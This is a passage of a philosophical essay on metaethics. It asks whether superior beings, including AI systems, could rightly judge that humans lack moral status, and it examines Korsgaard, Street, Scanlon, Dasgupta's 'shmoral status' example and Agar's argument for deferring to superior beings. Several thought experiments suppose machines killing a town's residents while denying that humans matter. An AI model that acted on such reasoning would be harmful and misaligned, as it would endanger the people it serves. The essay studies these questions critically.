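The argument therefore depends on what the newcomers demand from others. They may demand nothing from humans, who can neither help nor harm them. But suppose that one newcomer wrecks another's work, and the victim complains that it had plans of its own which deserved respect. That reason also applies to humans, who have plans of their own. The victim could say instead that its plans deserve respect because it is extremely intelligent, but its intelligence wasn't why it took up those plans. It thought them worth pursuing because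 they mattered to it, and humans can say the same of theirs.

The newcomers have one reply to Korsgaard. They could say that they never thought anyone's plans deserved respect, and that they leave one another alone only because they would lose too much by fighting. Such beings would make bargains but would never feel wronged. Korsgaard's argument has little force against them unless she can show that nobody can reason about what to do without making stronger claims on others.

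Other Kantians think the problem is starting with a solitary agent. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, argues that an individualistic conception of agency can't account for the social side of morality, and proposes a social one. O'Neill starts with a plurality of agents who depend on one another and have no instinct or law that already coordinates them. They need principles that all of them could follow, and a group can't coherently adopt a principle that destroys the agency of some of its members. That rules out injury, coercion and deception within the group. It is less clear why invulnerable newcomers should count humans as members, since O'Neill's agents need shared principles partly because they are vulnerable to one another.

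### Creatures that cannot legislate

Kant thought that only beings capable of morality are ends in themselves, which leaves out most animals. Korsgaard came to think that his own argument covers them. The book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) develops this claim, and *Valuing Our Humanity* sketches it.

On Korsgaard's account, a rational choice involves two claims. When Elena decides to see a dentist about her toothache, she claims the standing to make a decision that she and others should respect. Only rational beings can claim that. But before she decides, she also treats the end of her toothache as worth having because it would be good for *her*. Korsgaard thinks this second claim concerns Elena's status as a creature with a good of its own. Only rational beings have to ask whether what is good for them is worth pursuing, but they share many of the interests they judge worth pursuing with other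 animals, such as avoiding suffering, satisfying natural needs and looking after their young. Someone who takes these interests to matter in her own case must therefore take them to matter in a pig's case too.

Kahn (2023) objects that Korsgaard can't rule out that people value their animal nature only as the animal nature of *rational* beings. Elena might think her toothache matters because it happens to someone who can reason. Most people don't think about pain this way, since few would say that a toothache matters less to a baby because the baby can't reason. But Korsgaard claims that people are committed to valuing animals, so she has to show that Kahn's alternative is incoherent, not just unusual.

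If the extension works, it gives humans a second defence. Even if the newcomers decided, as Sparrow's long-lived creatures might, that what humans do hardly counts as reasoning, they would still have to explain why their own good matters and the good of humans doesn't.

John Stuart Mill held that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, and Korsgaard asks for whom it would be better. She argues that what is good for a creature depends on its nature. Pigs love rooting in straw and have no capacity for poetry, so a pig misses nothing by living without it. People can value their moral nature by trying to live up to it, without looking down on creatures that have none, just as a man can think it very important to be a good father without thinking badly of men who have no children. The newcomers may enjoy things no human could understand. On this view, that would make human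 lives different from theirs but wouldn't show that what is good for humans matters less.

### Declining to be an agent

Korsgaard thinks these commitments are part of what it is to be an agent. She compares agents to houses. A house is for sheltering people, so a leaky one is defective by the standard that makes it a house, and a structure that gave no shelter at all wouldn't be a house. Philosophers call such standards constitutive. If valuing humanity is a constitutive standard of agency, no agent can reject it as a rule imposed by someone else.

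The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever is constitutive of agency. If the shmagent is told that it can't be an agent unless it values humanity, it can reply that it is content not to be one. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces without trying to achieve checkmate may not be playing chess, but that gives them a reason to aim for checkmate only if they have a reason to play chess.

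One answer is that nobody can decline to be an agent. Anyone who asks whether there is reason to be an agent is already acting as one by weighing reasons, whereas a person can ask whether to play chess without playing it. But being unable to stop an activity does not give it authority, since a prisoner forced to play chess all his life might still see no point in winning.

Defenders have better replies. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Matthew Silverstein argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection because both sides have misunderstood where agency's constitutive norm gets its authority. Hille Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents. This seems right, since a person has reason to avoid burns because they hurt, even if she has no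 reason to be a creature that feels pain.

Enoch's challenge is still hard to answer when we ask what agency requires. The newcomers plan, argue and correct their mistakes. If that is enough to make them agents, their agency doesn't obviously require them to value humans. If agents must also value every rational being, the newcomers may not be agents, and they can fairly ask what they are missing. Korsgaard needs an account of agency that includes the newcomers and still supports the conclusion that humans matter.

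### The perfectly coherent Caligula

Street, whose evolutionary argument against realism appeared earlier, thinks that no idea of agency will do both. She agrees with Korsgaard that normative truths depend on the standpoint of someone who values things. But as a Humean, she thinks reasoning can tell agents what follows from their values and can't supply the values they start with. Claims about what an agent has reason to do are therefore true or false only relative to that agent's standpoint.

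Humeans illustrate this with an idealised version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer as much as possible, knows all the relevant facts, and has perfectly coherent values. Kantians think such a person is impossible, because anyone who valued anything would be committed to valuing humanity. Realists can accept that he is possible but insist that he has reason not to torture anyone. Street accepts that he is possible and that he has reason to torture.

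Even so, Caligula can make mistakes. If he poisons a well because he wrongly believes it supplies a town, he is wrong about what his own aim gives him reason to do, and he would still be wrong if all of Rome approved. So Street's view is not a version of the ascription view. But on her view, there may be no fact or argument that would show Caligula that his victims' suffering counts against torturing them. Street can still condemn him from her own standpoint and help to stop him, as long as she doesn't claim that he has overlooked a reason.

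Street thinks this relativism is less alarming than it sounds. Love is contingent, since a woman might never have met her husband, but it can still be compelling. Perhaps the same is true of moral commitments. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that love's power to move people differs from its authority. A woman may be unable to stop loving a man who mistreats her and still wonder whether she has good reason to stay.

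Some philosophers influenced by Hume have tried to avoid Street's conclusion about Caligula. James Lenman thinks a community whose members deliberate together over time can rule out torture for fun, and he treats Caligula's failure as political rather than as a defect in his reflection. Dale Dorsey says the immoralist is socially dysfunctional and undermines humans' shared understanding of themselves as socially productive beings. Both proposals help more against a human tyrant than against the newcomers, who could cooperate well with one another while excluding humans.

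Street herself has explored a more universal answer. She suggests that every agent faces the problem of attachment and loss, because it can lose whatever it cares about. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she proposes that the best solution might be to identify with a standpoint of pure awareness that doesn't belong to any particular being. Someone who did this would feel compassion for others. If this is the only good solution, the newcomers have reason to adopt it too. But they might find another, such as making very reliable copies of everything they love, and Street would have to show that it was worse.

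If Korsgaard is right, the newcomers are committed to recognising humans whatever they value, and their announcement is a mistake in reasoning. On Street's view, this depends on what they value. Suppose they value curiosity wherever it occurs but have never noticed that human children are curious. Their own values then imply that humans matter at least somewhat, and a human who pointed this out would be correcting them. But if they care only about their own kind, they may not be making a mistake.

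### What no one could reasonably reject

Contractualists ask what principles people could justify to one another. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines people who know the relevant facts, are under no pressure, and are looking for principles they can all accept. On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks any principles that no one in that position could reasonably reject. The agreement is hypothetical, so no one needs to have actually made it.

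Suppose the newcomers propose a principle that would let them kill humans whenever they want land. Humans would object that they would die. The newcomers' objection to forbidding the killing would be that they would have to build somewhere else. The humans' objection is much stronger, so they can reasonably reject the newcomers' principle. The newcomers' strength doesn't affect this result, because Scanlon's agreement is unforced. It would matter in Harman's bargain, where invulnerable beings would have no reason to agree to anything.

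Scanlon is a constructivist about right and wrong but not about reasons in general. He thinks no procedure could construct all reasons, because people have to rely on some judgements about reasons to carry one out. The humans' objection is strong only if the loss of a human life is a serious reason against a principle. Critics such as Joseph Raz say that Scanlon's test gives answers only because its users bring moral views to it. The newcomers could exploit this by saying that human deaths provide no reason. They could also say that "no one" never included humans.

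Peter Carruthers, another contractualist, thinks of morality as rules that rational agents would agree on to govern their dealings with one another, and he denies that animals have moral standing of their own. His view risks excluding infants and people with severe cognitive impairments as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers and Christopher Morris try to include them by arguing that rational agents could reasonably refuse any agreement that failed to protect their children and others they care about. The rules would therefore have to protect these people.

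Philosophers dispute whether this gives anyone moral status. If the rules protect a baby only because its parents would otherwise leave the agreement, the reason for not hurting the baby seems to concern the parents. Humans would be in a similar position if the newcomers protected them only because a few newcomers had grown fond of them, as people protect their neighbours' dogs. But under Carruthers's theory, adult humans have a stronger claim, because they are rational agents and can take part in the agreement themselves.

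In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend a criterion that doesn't mention species or feelings. They take it from John Rawls, the American political philosopher who introduced the term "constructivism" into moral theory. Rawls held that a person has two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is worth doing in life. Anyone who has both counts as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice.

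Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle have both and be a person, able to make valid claims on its own behalf. They don't think any current AI has these powers, or that future systems will acquire them unless designers build them in. One difficulty is that the two powers have to persist over a life, while a running copy of a language model may last only a few minutes.

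They see four ways to respond. People could add sentience to Rawls's criterion, abandon the criterion, give artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans, or accept them as persons and rethink what persons owe one another. They tentatively favour the last. An artificial person's conditions for continued existence might be very different from a human's, and its motives for cooperating might differ too, so the same rules might not suit both.

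The criterion sets a threshold of ability, and most adult humans reach it because they understand fairness and have ideas about how to live. Superior beings could be persons even if they felt nothing. Their greater intelligence wouldn't make humans any less persons. They might owe humans different things from what humans owe one another, but humans would still have valid claims.

Rawls called the criterion a political conception because it avoids disputed theories of the mind or the soul, so that citizens who disagree about those theories can still accept it. But he addressed it only to people who want to live together on fair terms. The newcomers could understand it perfectly and reply that they don't want to share a society with humans.

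### Idealised judges

Another group of theories defines moral truth by the responses of an imaginary judge. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would respond to it in a certain way. Applied to moral status, this would mean that humans matter if any ideal observer would respond to harming a human as a wrong done to that human. The observer doesn't need to exist, just as engineers can say how a ball would roll on a perfectly flat surface without such a surface existing.

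Firth listed the features such an observer would have. Superior intelligence would bring a being closer to some of them than to others:

| Firth's ideal observer | What superior intelligence would add |
|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | More facts, though not all of them |
| Vividly imagines every relevant experience at once | Perhaps a lot, but less for experiences unlike its own |
| Has no special interest in particular people or things | Nothing |
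| Has no emotions towards particular people, such as jealousy | Nothing |
| Is consistent | Probably a great deal |
| Is otherwise normal | Unclear, since Firth had humans in mind |

The newcomers don't meet these conditions. However much they know, they don't know everything, and they have their own projects and companions to favour. They also have a stake in the question, since their lives are easier if humans don't matter. When they announce that humans have no moral status, they are at most predicting what an ideal observer would say, and their announcement doesn't make it true in the way an umpire's call makes a player out.

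Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, offers a different ideal in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argues that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do in their actual circumstances if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making their desires as coherent and unified as possible. A recovering alcoholic's fully rational self might be able to drink safely, but would want the actual alcoholic to stay out of the bar.

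Smith adds that there are moral facts only if all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If the coherent Caligula could be fully rational and still want people to suffer, fully rational agents would not all converge. Smith hopes that a complete process of reasoning would lead everyone away from such desires, but he has no proof.

On Smith's theory, if fully rational humans and fully rational newcomers would disagree about whether humans matter, there would be no fact about what everyone has reason to do, so the theory doesn't favour the newcomers. Humans would have no moral status of the kind the theory describes. The newcomers would also have none if fully rational humans and newcomers disagreed in the same way about the reasons for sparing them.

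Even if all rational agents would eventually converge, the values they started with can make a great deal of difference before they do. Superior beings may have started from values that left humans out, and reasoned a long way without yet correcting this. Their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they have finished reasoning, because beings with a common history can agree for other reasons. Agar relies on Smith's theory in arguing that humans should defer to superior beings, so he needs to show that their actual judgements are a good guide to those of fully rational beings.

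Being closer to the ideal has some value. If the newcomers can show that a human belief about moral status depends on a false belief about brains, humans should give up the false belief and check whether they still have reason to hold the moral one. But a judge who is closer to the ideal in some ways is not always closer to the right answer. A patient who learns that an operation kills one person in fifty, but not that the illness kills half of those who refuse the operation, knows more than before but is more likely to choose badly. Similarly, newcomers who understood every human brain but had no idea what it is like to grieve might judge humans less accurately than a being that knew less but had grieved for a friend.

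## Whether superior beings would mean the same thing by moral status

When the newcomers announce that humans don't matter, they contradict what humans believe only if both groups mean the same thing by "matter." A New Yorker who says that an office is on the first floor and a Londoner who says that it isn't may both be right, because the first floor is at street level in New York and one flight up in London. The newcomers' word for moral status might likewise differ in meaning from ours.

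### Moral status and shmoral status

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta describes such a case in *The Meta-Ethics of AI* (2020). Suppose that humans apply "moral status" only to carbon-based sentient beings, such as people and dogs, while intelligent machines apply their own term, "shmoral status", only to silicon-based beings. Humans say that humans have moral status and machines don't, machines say that machines have shmoral status and humans don't, and both claims are true.

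Suppose the machines clear a town to build a power station, killing everyone who lives there. Humans protest that the victims had moral status. The machines agree, since the victims were plainly carbon-based and sentient, but reply that none of them had shmoral status. Humans might add that there was a strong reason not to kill them. The machines can accept that too, but say that there was no *shreason* not to, and that machines act on shreasons. If humans later dismantle a thinking machine for its parts, they can answer its friends in the same way. Neither side has refuted the other, because neither has denied anything the other said.

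Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, examines cases like this in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). They are troubling only if the rival words are used for the same purpose. McPherson's review of the book discusses a "Bad Guy" whose bad actions fit his own community's standards perfectly. If those standards were just the rules of a horrible game that he loved, we could criticise him for playing it. But suppose he uses his community's word, "ought*", to decide what to do and whom to blame, as we use "ought". When we say that he ought not to have done something, he can correctly reply that he ought* to have done it. He can answer every further criticism in the same way, and can criticise us in his own terms without error.

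### Moral Twin Earth

One thought experiment suggests that such communities would disagree. It adapts Hilary Putnam's from 1975, in which he imagined a planet called Twin Earth. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which Putnam called XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". Putnam argued that their word refers to XYZ, while ours refers to H2O. So if a visitor from Earth says that the rivers contain no water and a local says that they do, both are right.

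Some naturalists, notably Richard Boyd, similarly hold that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example that if maximising happiness regulates our practice of praising actions, then "right" refers to maximising happiness.

In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons objected by imagining a Moral Twin Earth. Its people use "right" and "wrong" to guide and criticise conduct, just as we do, but a different property regulates their use of these words. On Boyd's theory, their words would refer to different properties from ours, so a moral argument between the two planets would be like the one about water. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly the wrong result, because the two sides would really be disagreeing about morality, and they conclude that Boyd's theory is false. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* reports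 that they think the argument undercuts almost every naturalist form of moral realism.

We can easily adapt their case to moral status. Suppose that the capacity to suffer regulates our use of "moral status", while the capacity to keep agreements regulates its use on Moral Twin Earth. If people from there told us that newborn babies have no moral status, most parents would think they were disagreeing with us rather than using the term in a different sense.

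In Dasgupta's case, both sides seem to be saying something true, while in Horgan and Timmons's they seem to disagree. The cases rely on different assumptions about meaning. Dasgupta assumes that words used for the same purpose can refer to different properties, as when humans and machines each use their own word to decide whom to spare. Horgan and Timmons's intuition suggests that moral words used for the same purpose mean the same thing, however differently people apply them.

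Some philosophers distrust the intuition. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example lacks detail and becomes less convincing once someone fills it in. Jorn Sonderholm has tried to debunk the intuitions behind it, and Horgan and Timmons defend them against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

We may be able to keep the intuition without concluding that one side has said something false. Two sisters who inherit a house may agree on every fact about it and still be in conflict, because one wants to sell it and the other wants to live there. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* suggests that moral disputes are similar. People's moral judgements may describe different natural properties on the two planets, but the final "ought" that a person uses to settle what to do expresses an attitude and doesn't describe anything. The parents and their visitors would then be in conflict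 over how to treat babies, even if both described the babies correctly.

This seems the best account of both cases. It explains why the argument about babies feels different from the one about water, since what people call the liquid in a river need not affect what anyone does. It also fits the machines, who are in conflict with humans over whether to clear the town. But it means both sides still have something to settle once they have stated every truth about moral status and shmoral status.

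### Dasgupta's argument

What they have to settle, in Dasgupta's view, is which standards to use. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans and machines can both be right by their own standards, so the question that matters is which standards to use.
2. Unless reality itself privileges some standards over others, all standards are on a par.
3. Reality doesn't privilege any.
4. So all standards are on a par, and the question has no right answer.

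The second step is plausible because comparing standards requires a standard. If humans ask which standards are *better*, the machines can ask which are *shbetter*, and each side will probably favour its own standards.

The subtitle of Dasgupta's paper asks whether machines are "beholden to normative joints". The metaphor comes from Plato, who compared good classification to carving an animal at its joints. Biologists who classify whales with mammals rather than fish seem to be following a division that already exists in nature. A normative joint would be a division of this kind between, for example, beings that ought to be spared and the rest, and Dasgupta denies that any exist.

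He uses football's offside rule to show that moral realism doesn't supply one. An attacker is offside if, roughly, fewer than two opponents are between him and their goal line when a teammate passes to him. Where the players are standing is a mind-independent fact, which a camera can record and a referee can get wrong. But people invented the rule that makes it important. Until 1925 the rule required three opponents, and the lawmakers reduced the number because they wanted more goals, not because they had discovered a mistake about where anyone was standing.

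Suppose, similarly, that moral status is the capacity to suffer, and that crabs have it whatever anyone thinks. Whether a being has a silicon brain doesn't depend on opinion either. A realist about both properties still has to choose which one to use in deciding whom to spare. Having to make this choice doesn't commit the realist to the ascription view, since nobody's practices make the crab able to suffer.

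Realists can object that moral status isn't like a position on a pitch, because a being that has it gives others reasons. But the machines have shreasons, and those might be equally real. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, imagines an oracle who tells us that there are mind-independent facts about what we ought to do and that nearly all our beliefs about them are true. A realist might feel completely vindicated, but the oracle could consistently tell the machines the same thing about what they shought to do.

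*Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) defines "mere realism" as the view that there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do. Mere realism is compatible with everything the oracle told both sides. "Ardent realism" adds that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. Eklund suspects that many realists have wanted this without noticing that ordinary moral realism doesn't provide it.

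Dasgupta posted his paper as a draft in November 2020 and never published it in that form. By 2024 much of its content had gone into *Practical Nihilism*, forthcoming in *Oxford Studies in Metaethics*. *Practical Nihilism* argues that no practical question about what to do, who to be or what to value has a right answer. The most developed replies to this kind of argument come from the debate over Eklund's book.

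### Whether a word's job settles what it refers to

One could resist the argument by denying that humans and machines could both be right. Perhaps a word's role determines what it refers to. In logic, for example, if someone infers "P and Q" from P together with Q, and infers each of them from "P and Q", their word for "and" seems to have only one possible meaning. If moral words work the same way, "shmoral status" refers to the same property as "moral status", and either humans or machines are wrong about who has it.

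But the way people use a moral word to guide action seems to leave too much open about what the word refers to. Knowing that people use a word to decide whom to spare doesn't settle whether it applies to crabs. Eklund points out that leading theories of reference also appeal to other things, such as what causes people to use a word or what they commonly believe about its subject. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, also argue that the roles of such words in guiding and motivating action don't determine their reference.

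A more detailed description of the job moral judgements do might help. The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that they prescribe actions, apply equally to everyone in the same position and override other considerations. From these features he tried to derive a version of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. But the more specific the job, the easier it is to imagine beings whose judgements do a slightly different job. The machines' judgements might prescribe actions and override other considerations as ours do, but allow exceptions for the machines that built the others. Even if Hare had shown what follows from making *moral* judgements, these machines could ask why they should make that kind. David Enoch used his "shmagent" to put a similar question to Korsgaard.

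McPherson raises a different difficulty by imagining a logical word that works like "and" until a certain date and like "or" afterwards. Its logical role settles exactly what it means, but nobody would suppose that using it is objectively better than the alternatives. Similarly, the moral words of humans and machines could be bound to refer to the same property without that property, or the practice of going by it, being objectively better than the alternatives.

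The proposal is most plausible for very general words such as "ought", which have little content beyond their function. If it works only for such words, the newcomers could share our word "ought" but not our term "moral status". That would be useful to humans, who could grant that they lack whatever status the newcomers have in mind and still ask whether the newcomers ought to kill them. Both sides would understand that question the same way, and one of them could be wrong about the answer.

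### Whether reality takes sides

Ardent realists reject Dasgupta's third step, but they have to explain what it means for reality to privilege a standard. Eklund thinks they face a dilemma. If they say the privileged standards are the ones we ought to use, the machines can reply that theirs are the ones they shought to use, which leaves open whose standards are privileged. If they instead identify privilege with a descriptive feature, such as marking a deep division in nature, the machines can accept that sentience marks a deeper division than silicon does and ask what that has to do with whom to spare. Nobody thinks electric charge should decide whom to spare, although it is about as fundamental as any property we know of.

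In *Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority* (2017), Dasgupta argues that the properties non-naturalists believe in would have no authority over us. If the machines agreed that sparing humans had the non-naturalist's property of goodness, they could still ask why they should care about that property, and calling it "goodness" wouldn't give them a reason to.

Eklund considers whether expressivism could help. Camil Golub, an expressivist, argues that if two communities' concepts really compete, we can use ordinary moral argument to show that our claims are true and theirs are false. In the case of the machines, we would argue that suffering matters regardless of what a brain is made of. Eklund replies that this doesn't explain why their claims would be false, and that a realist could also give any explanation Golub could. He concludes that expressivism offers no new solution.

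McPherson is more optimistic about ardent realism. He complains that Eklund's book dismisses the appeal to special properties in a single paragraph. He compares ardent realism with Ted Sider's view that reality has a logical structure. Someone who agrees with Sider can say that "and" matches this structure and that a gerrymandered rival doesn't. People who think reality has no such structure can still understand the claim. An ardent realist could similarly claim that "ought" is privileged, even without being able to define privilege in other terms.

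This is a fair defence against the charge that ardent realism makes no sense, but it's less help in an actual dispute with superior beings. Even if reality favours one set of standards, humans and superior beings may each believe that it favours theirs, and ardent realism provides no way to tell who is right.

Dasgupta's argument also faces a problem, because something like it seems to apply to beliefs. As well as shreasons for action, the machines might have *shmevidence*, which supports the prediction that the sun won't rise tomorrow. Most people would say the machines were wrong about the world, not just using a different standard. If reality can favour evidence over shmevidence, it's less strange to suppose that it could favour some standards of conduct too. Dasgupta accepts the wider conclusion, arguing in *From Plotinus to Rorty* (2024) that either all of reality has a purely normative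 source, or both the true and the good are social constructions with no objective basis.

Many people will take that as a reason to doubt the argument, but they can't assume that conduct is like belief. Machines that relied on shmevidence will be surprised when the sun rises, whereas machines that spare only silicon-based beings may never be surprised at all. So Dasgupta hasn't proved that reality favours no standards of conduct, and ardent realists haven't clearly explained what it would be for reality to favour one.

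### Preferring our own standards

Even if nothing in reality makes our concept of moral status better than the alternatives, humans care about what happens to humans and dogs, and they would be horrified by a life in which only silicon mattered. It seems natural to say that this makes "moral status" the right concept *for us*, much as a vegetarian can sensibly prefer one restaurant guide to another without thinking it is objectively better.

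The preference doesn't refute Dasgupta, who denies only that reality privileges a standard. It also gives humans no argument against the machines, since the machines' preferences privilege "shmoral status" for them in the same way. And people can question their own preferences. A man who grew up caring only about his clan may wonder whether to go on living like that, and telling him that he prefers his present standards wouldn't help him decide.

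He can still make up his mind, though. Eklund discusses the suggestion that once we know what we ought to do and what we ought* to do, the remaining question of *what to do* calls for a decision rather than a belief. This would explain why the question seems real even if no fact answers it. It also suggests that preferences help by being part of what we decide with, though they don't show that our standards are correct.

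The argument is meant to show that all standards are "on a par" in the sense that nothing in reality makes one of them correct rather than another. But "on a par" can also be taken to mean that no standard is better than any other, so that we might as well adopt the machines'. That is a judgement about what is better, and by human standards it's false, because standards that permit killing everyone in a town are much worse than standards that forbid it. Someone who accepts the whole argument can still defend the town, provided they don't claim that reality makes their standards the correct ones.

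### A true answer to another question

The newcomers have been right whenever humans could check their claims, which is evidence that their announcement is true, but only in the sense they intend. To learn that sense, humans would have to study how the newcomers use the word translated as "moral status". A human linguist might find that they use it as humans do, to guide what they protect and whom they blame, but apply it only to beings that can follow a single line of thought for a century. Humans could then readily agree that no human has moral status in the newcomers' sense.

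Learning what superior beings mean by "moral status" would tell humans something important about how those beings are likely to behave, but not how humans should treat one another. Similarly, in societies that practised duelling, an opponent of the practice could admit that refusing a challenge was exactly what "dishonourable" meant, and that a duellist knew the code far better than he did. But the duellist's expertise didn't settle whether he should let another man shoot at him.

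The newcomers could also learn our term. With enough study they might apply it more accurately than we do and notice, for instance, that some animal we ignore has the features that lead us to protect dogs. Their judgments would then bear directly on how we live. But if our term worked as Dasgupta imagines, they could hardly use it to say that humans have no moral status, because they would see that humans are carbon-based and can feel.

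Beings that reason in unfamiliar ways may not fit either description neatly. Lu warns that theories designed for human moral talk may need substantial revision before they apply to an AI with an ethics of its own. Such an AI might have no term that means quite the same as "moral status". In that case, the sentence "humans have no moral status" might be a translator's best guess at a thought that no human language expresses, and humans would have to ask the AI what it planned to do as a result.

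## The argument that we should defer to superior beings about moral status

If the newcomers mean the same thing by "moral status" as humans do, their announcement contradicts what humans believe, and humans have to decide whose judgement to trust. In an article published online in 2012 and in print in 2013, Agar argues that humans should trust cognitively superior beings' sincere judgements about moral status, even when humans can't follow the reasons. He wanted to show that there could be post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, not that humans don't matter. He turned to deference because nobody seemed able to say what that higher status would be based on.

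### Buchanan's doubt

Allen Buchanan, who bases personhood on practical reason and mutual accountability, had raised that difficulty. In his view, a being's ability to answer for its reasons changes how others should treat it. They must reason with it instead of manipulating it, they need a special justification for coercing it, and they can hold it responsible for its actions. He finds it hard to see how any greater degree of the same ability could make a comparable difference.

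Buchanan therefore treats personhood as a threshold. *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn From Considering Their Possibility?* (Neiders, 2015) compares it to a driving licence, which gives a poor driver the same rights on the road as an excellent one. If someone's practical reasoning improved enormously, Buchanan writes, "the result presumably would be an enhanced person", with the same status as before.

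Buchanan also doubts that anyone can describe a higher threshold. We can easily imagine a being that reads all twenty volumes of the Oxford English Dictionary in minutes, but it is hard to see why killing it would be worse than killing one of us. He accepts that something may be possible even if people fail to imagine it, but he finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing until someone explains what a being would need to have it.

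### Agar's answers

Agar replies to the point about thresholds with Thomas Douglas's idea of a weak threshold, above which very large improvements might still raise status. Buchanan needs a strong threshold, above which no improvement raises status. The language school mentioned earlier must use weak thresholds, because it has an advanced class above the intermediate one. Perhaps every human person is in the intermediate class, and the differences between them are too small to matter.

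This shows that human equality is compatible with a higher status, but it doesn't show that personhood is a weak threshold. Neiders suspects that Agar has merely stipulated a different kind of threshold, and thinks the answer depends on which capacity makes someone a person. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed the capacity to have desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's desire to stop wanting cigarettes. It's not obvious that any improvement in this capacity would turn the smoker into a different kind of being.

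Agar's reply to the other doubt is that humans shouldn't expect to be able to describe a higher status. Suppose this status rests on a cognitive capacity, as personhood does for Buchanan. Agar thinks that anyone who really understands a form of reasoning can carry it out, at least haltingly. For example, someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of arithmetic, can work through the main steps with pencil and paper as well as repeat the conclusion. So if humans really understood the reasoning that made beings post-persons, they could do some of it themselves and would already be post-persons, though perhaps very weak reasoners. Agar (2012) had already concluded, in *Why we can't really say what post-persons are*, that when a description of post-persons fails to convince, the fault lies with its human audience.

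But people can often describe an ability they lack and see why it matters. Someone blind from birth can understand that sight lets others recognise a face across a room. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suggests that superior beings might experience other people's mental states directly while also reflecting on them from their own point of view. No human can do this, but it's easy to see why it might be better for moral agency than empathy. McMahan also suggests that these beings might have a strong kind of free will that many people wrongly believe humans have.

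So it may be possible to describe a higher moral status. If humans can't see why some superior ability would matter, they may be too limited to understand why, or the ability may not matter. Agar accepts that humans' failure to see why is consistent with both explanations, so he needs a further argument.

### The case for deferring

Agar's solution is to rely on beings who could understand what humans can't. In its strongest form, the argument runs roughly as follows:

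1. Questions about moral status have correct answers, and knowing the relevant facts and reasoning well help to find them.
2. Beings with far greater cognitive ability would know the relevant facts that humans know, and more besides, and would reason about them better.
3. So when they disagree with humans about moral status, they are more likely to be right.
4. When others are sincere and more likely to be right, we should accept their judgement over our own, unless we have a special reason not to.
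5. So humans should accept what such beings would sincerely conclude about moral status.
6. Such beings would probably conclude that there is a higher status than that of persons.
7. So humans should believe that there probably is one.

This argument doesn't require superior beings to exist, because humans would be deferring to a judgement they predict. But the newcomers have announced their judgement, so the first five steps are enough to create a problem. If those steps are sound, it seems that humans should believe they don't matter. Agar doesn't discuss such a verdict, but his reasons for deferring don't obviously exclude it.

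The main support for deferring is a comparison with mathematics. Agar says it still seems absurd to him that 0.99 recurring could equal 1, but he believes it because people who are much better at mathematics do. A short argument supports them, since a third is 0.33 recurring and three times that is 0.99 recurring. Someone can follow those steps and still feel that the number must fall slightly short of 1, and the sensible conclusion is that the feeling is unreliable. Humans also find it absurd that they might not matter, and a defender of deference can ask why that feeling should be any more reliable.

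Agar also appeals to Michael Smith's theory of moral truth. He accepts that superior beings wouldn't be fully rational in Smith's sense, but thinks their conclusions would be more likely than ours to survive at the limit of rational inquiry.

He restricts the argument to sincere beings. The newcomers might find humans easier to manage if humans believed they had no moral status, and a brilliant liar would be especially hard to catch. But sincere beings can still deceive themselves. Many slave owners were probably sincere when they said that the people they owned mattered less.

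David Wasserman was among the first to question whether humans should defer in this way. Neiders objects that students can in principle come to understand what their teachers tell them, whereas on Agar's account humans could never understand what makes post-persons superior. Neiders also asks how humans would recognise the beings they are supposed to trust. Students can usually see that a teacher solves problems they can't, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for judgements about moral status.

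### From three levels to a fourth

To predict what superior beings would conclude, Agar first argues that practical reasoning has no upper limit. Agar thinks it is more like mathematics, which almost certainly contains truths beyond the reach of any human, than like knowledge of English, which is limited to what its speakers collectively know. Neiders isn't sure. If a doctor has to treat a well-understood illness with a certain drug, there may be a best decision that no amount of intelligence could improve. But many decisions are much harder, so Agar can reasonably say that practical reasoning could go far beyond the human level.

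He then points to three levels of moral status within the range we know:

- Rocks have zero status.
- Sentient beings that aren't persons, such as sheep and toads, matter for their own sake, but less than persons do.
- Persons matter most.

Someone who rescued a rock from a burning building and left a cat behind would make a moral mistake, and so would someone who rescued the cat and left a person. Since the range we have experience of contains these three levels of moral status, Agar thinks the vast range above it probably contains more. He compares this to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Scientists know of only one planet with intelligent life, but there are billions of others, and intelligent life may well have arisen elsewhere. He considers his argument stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

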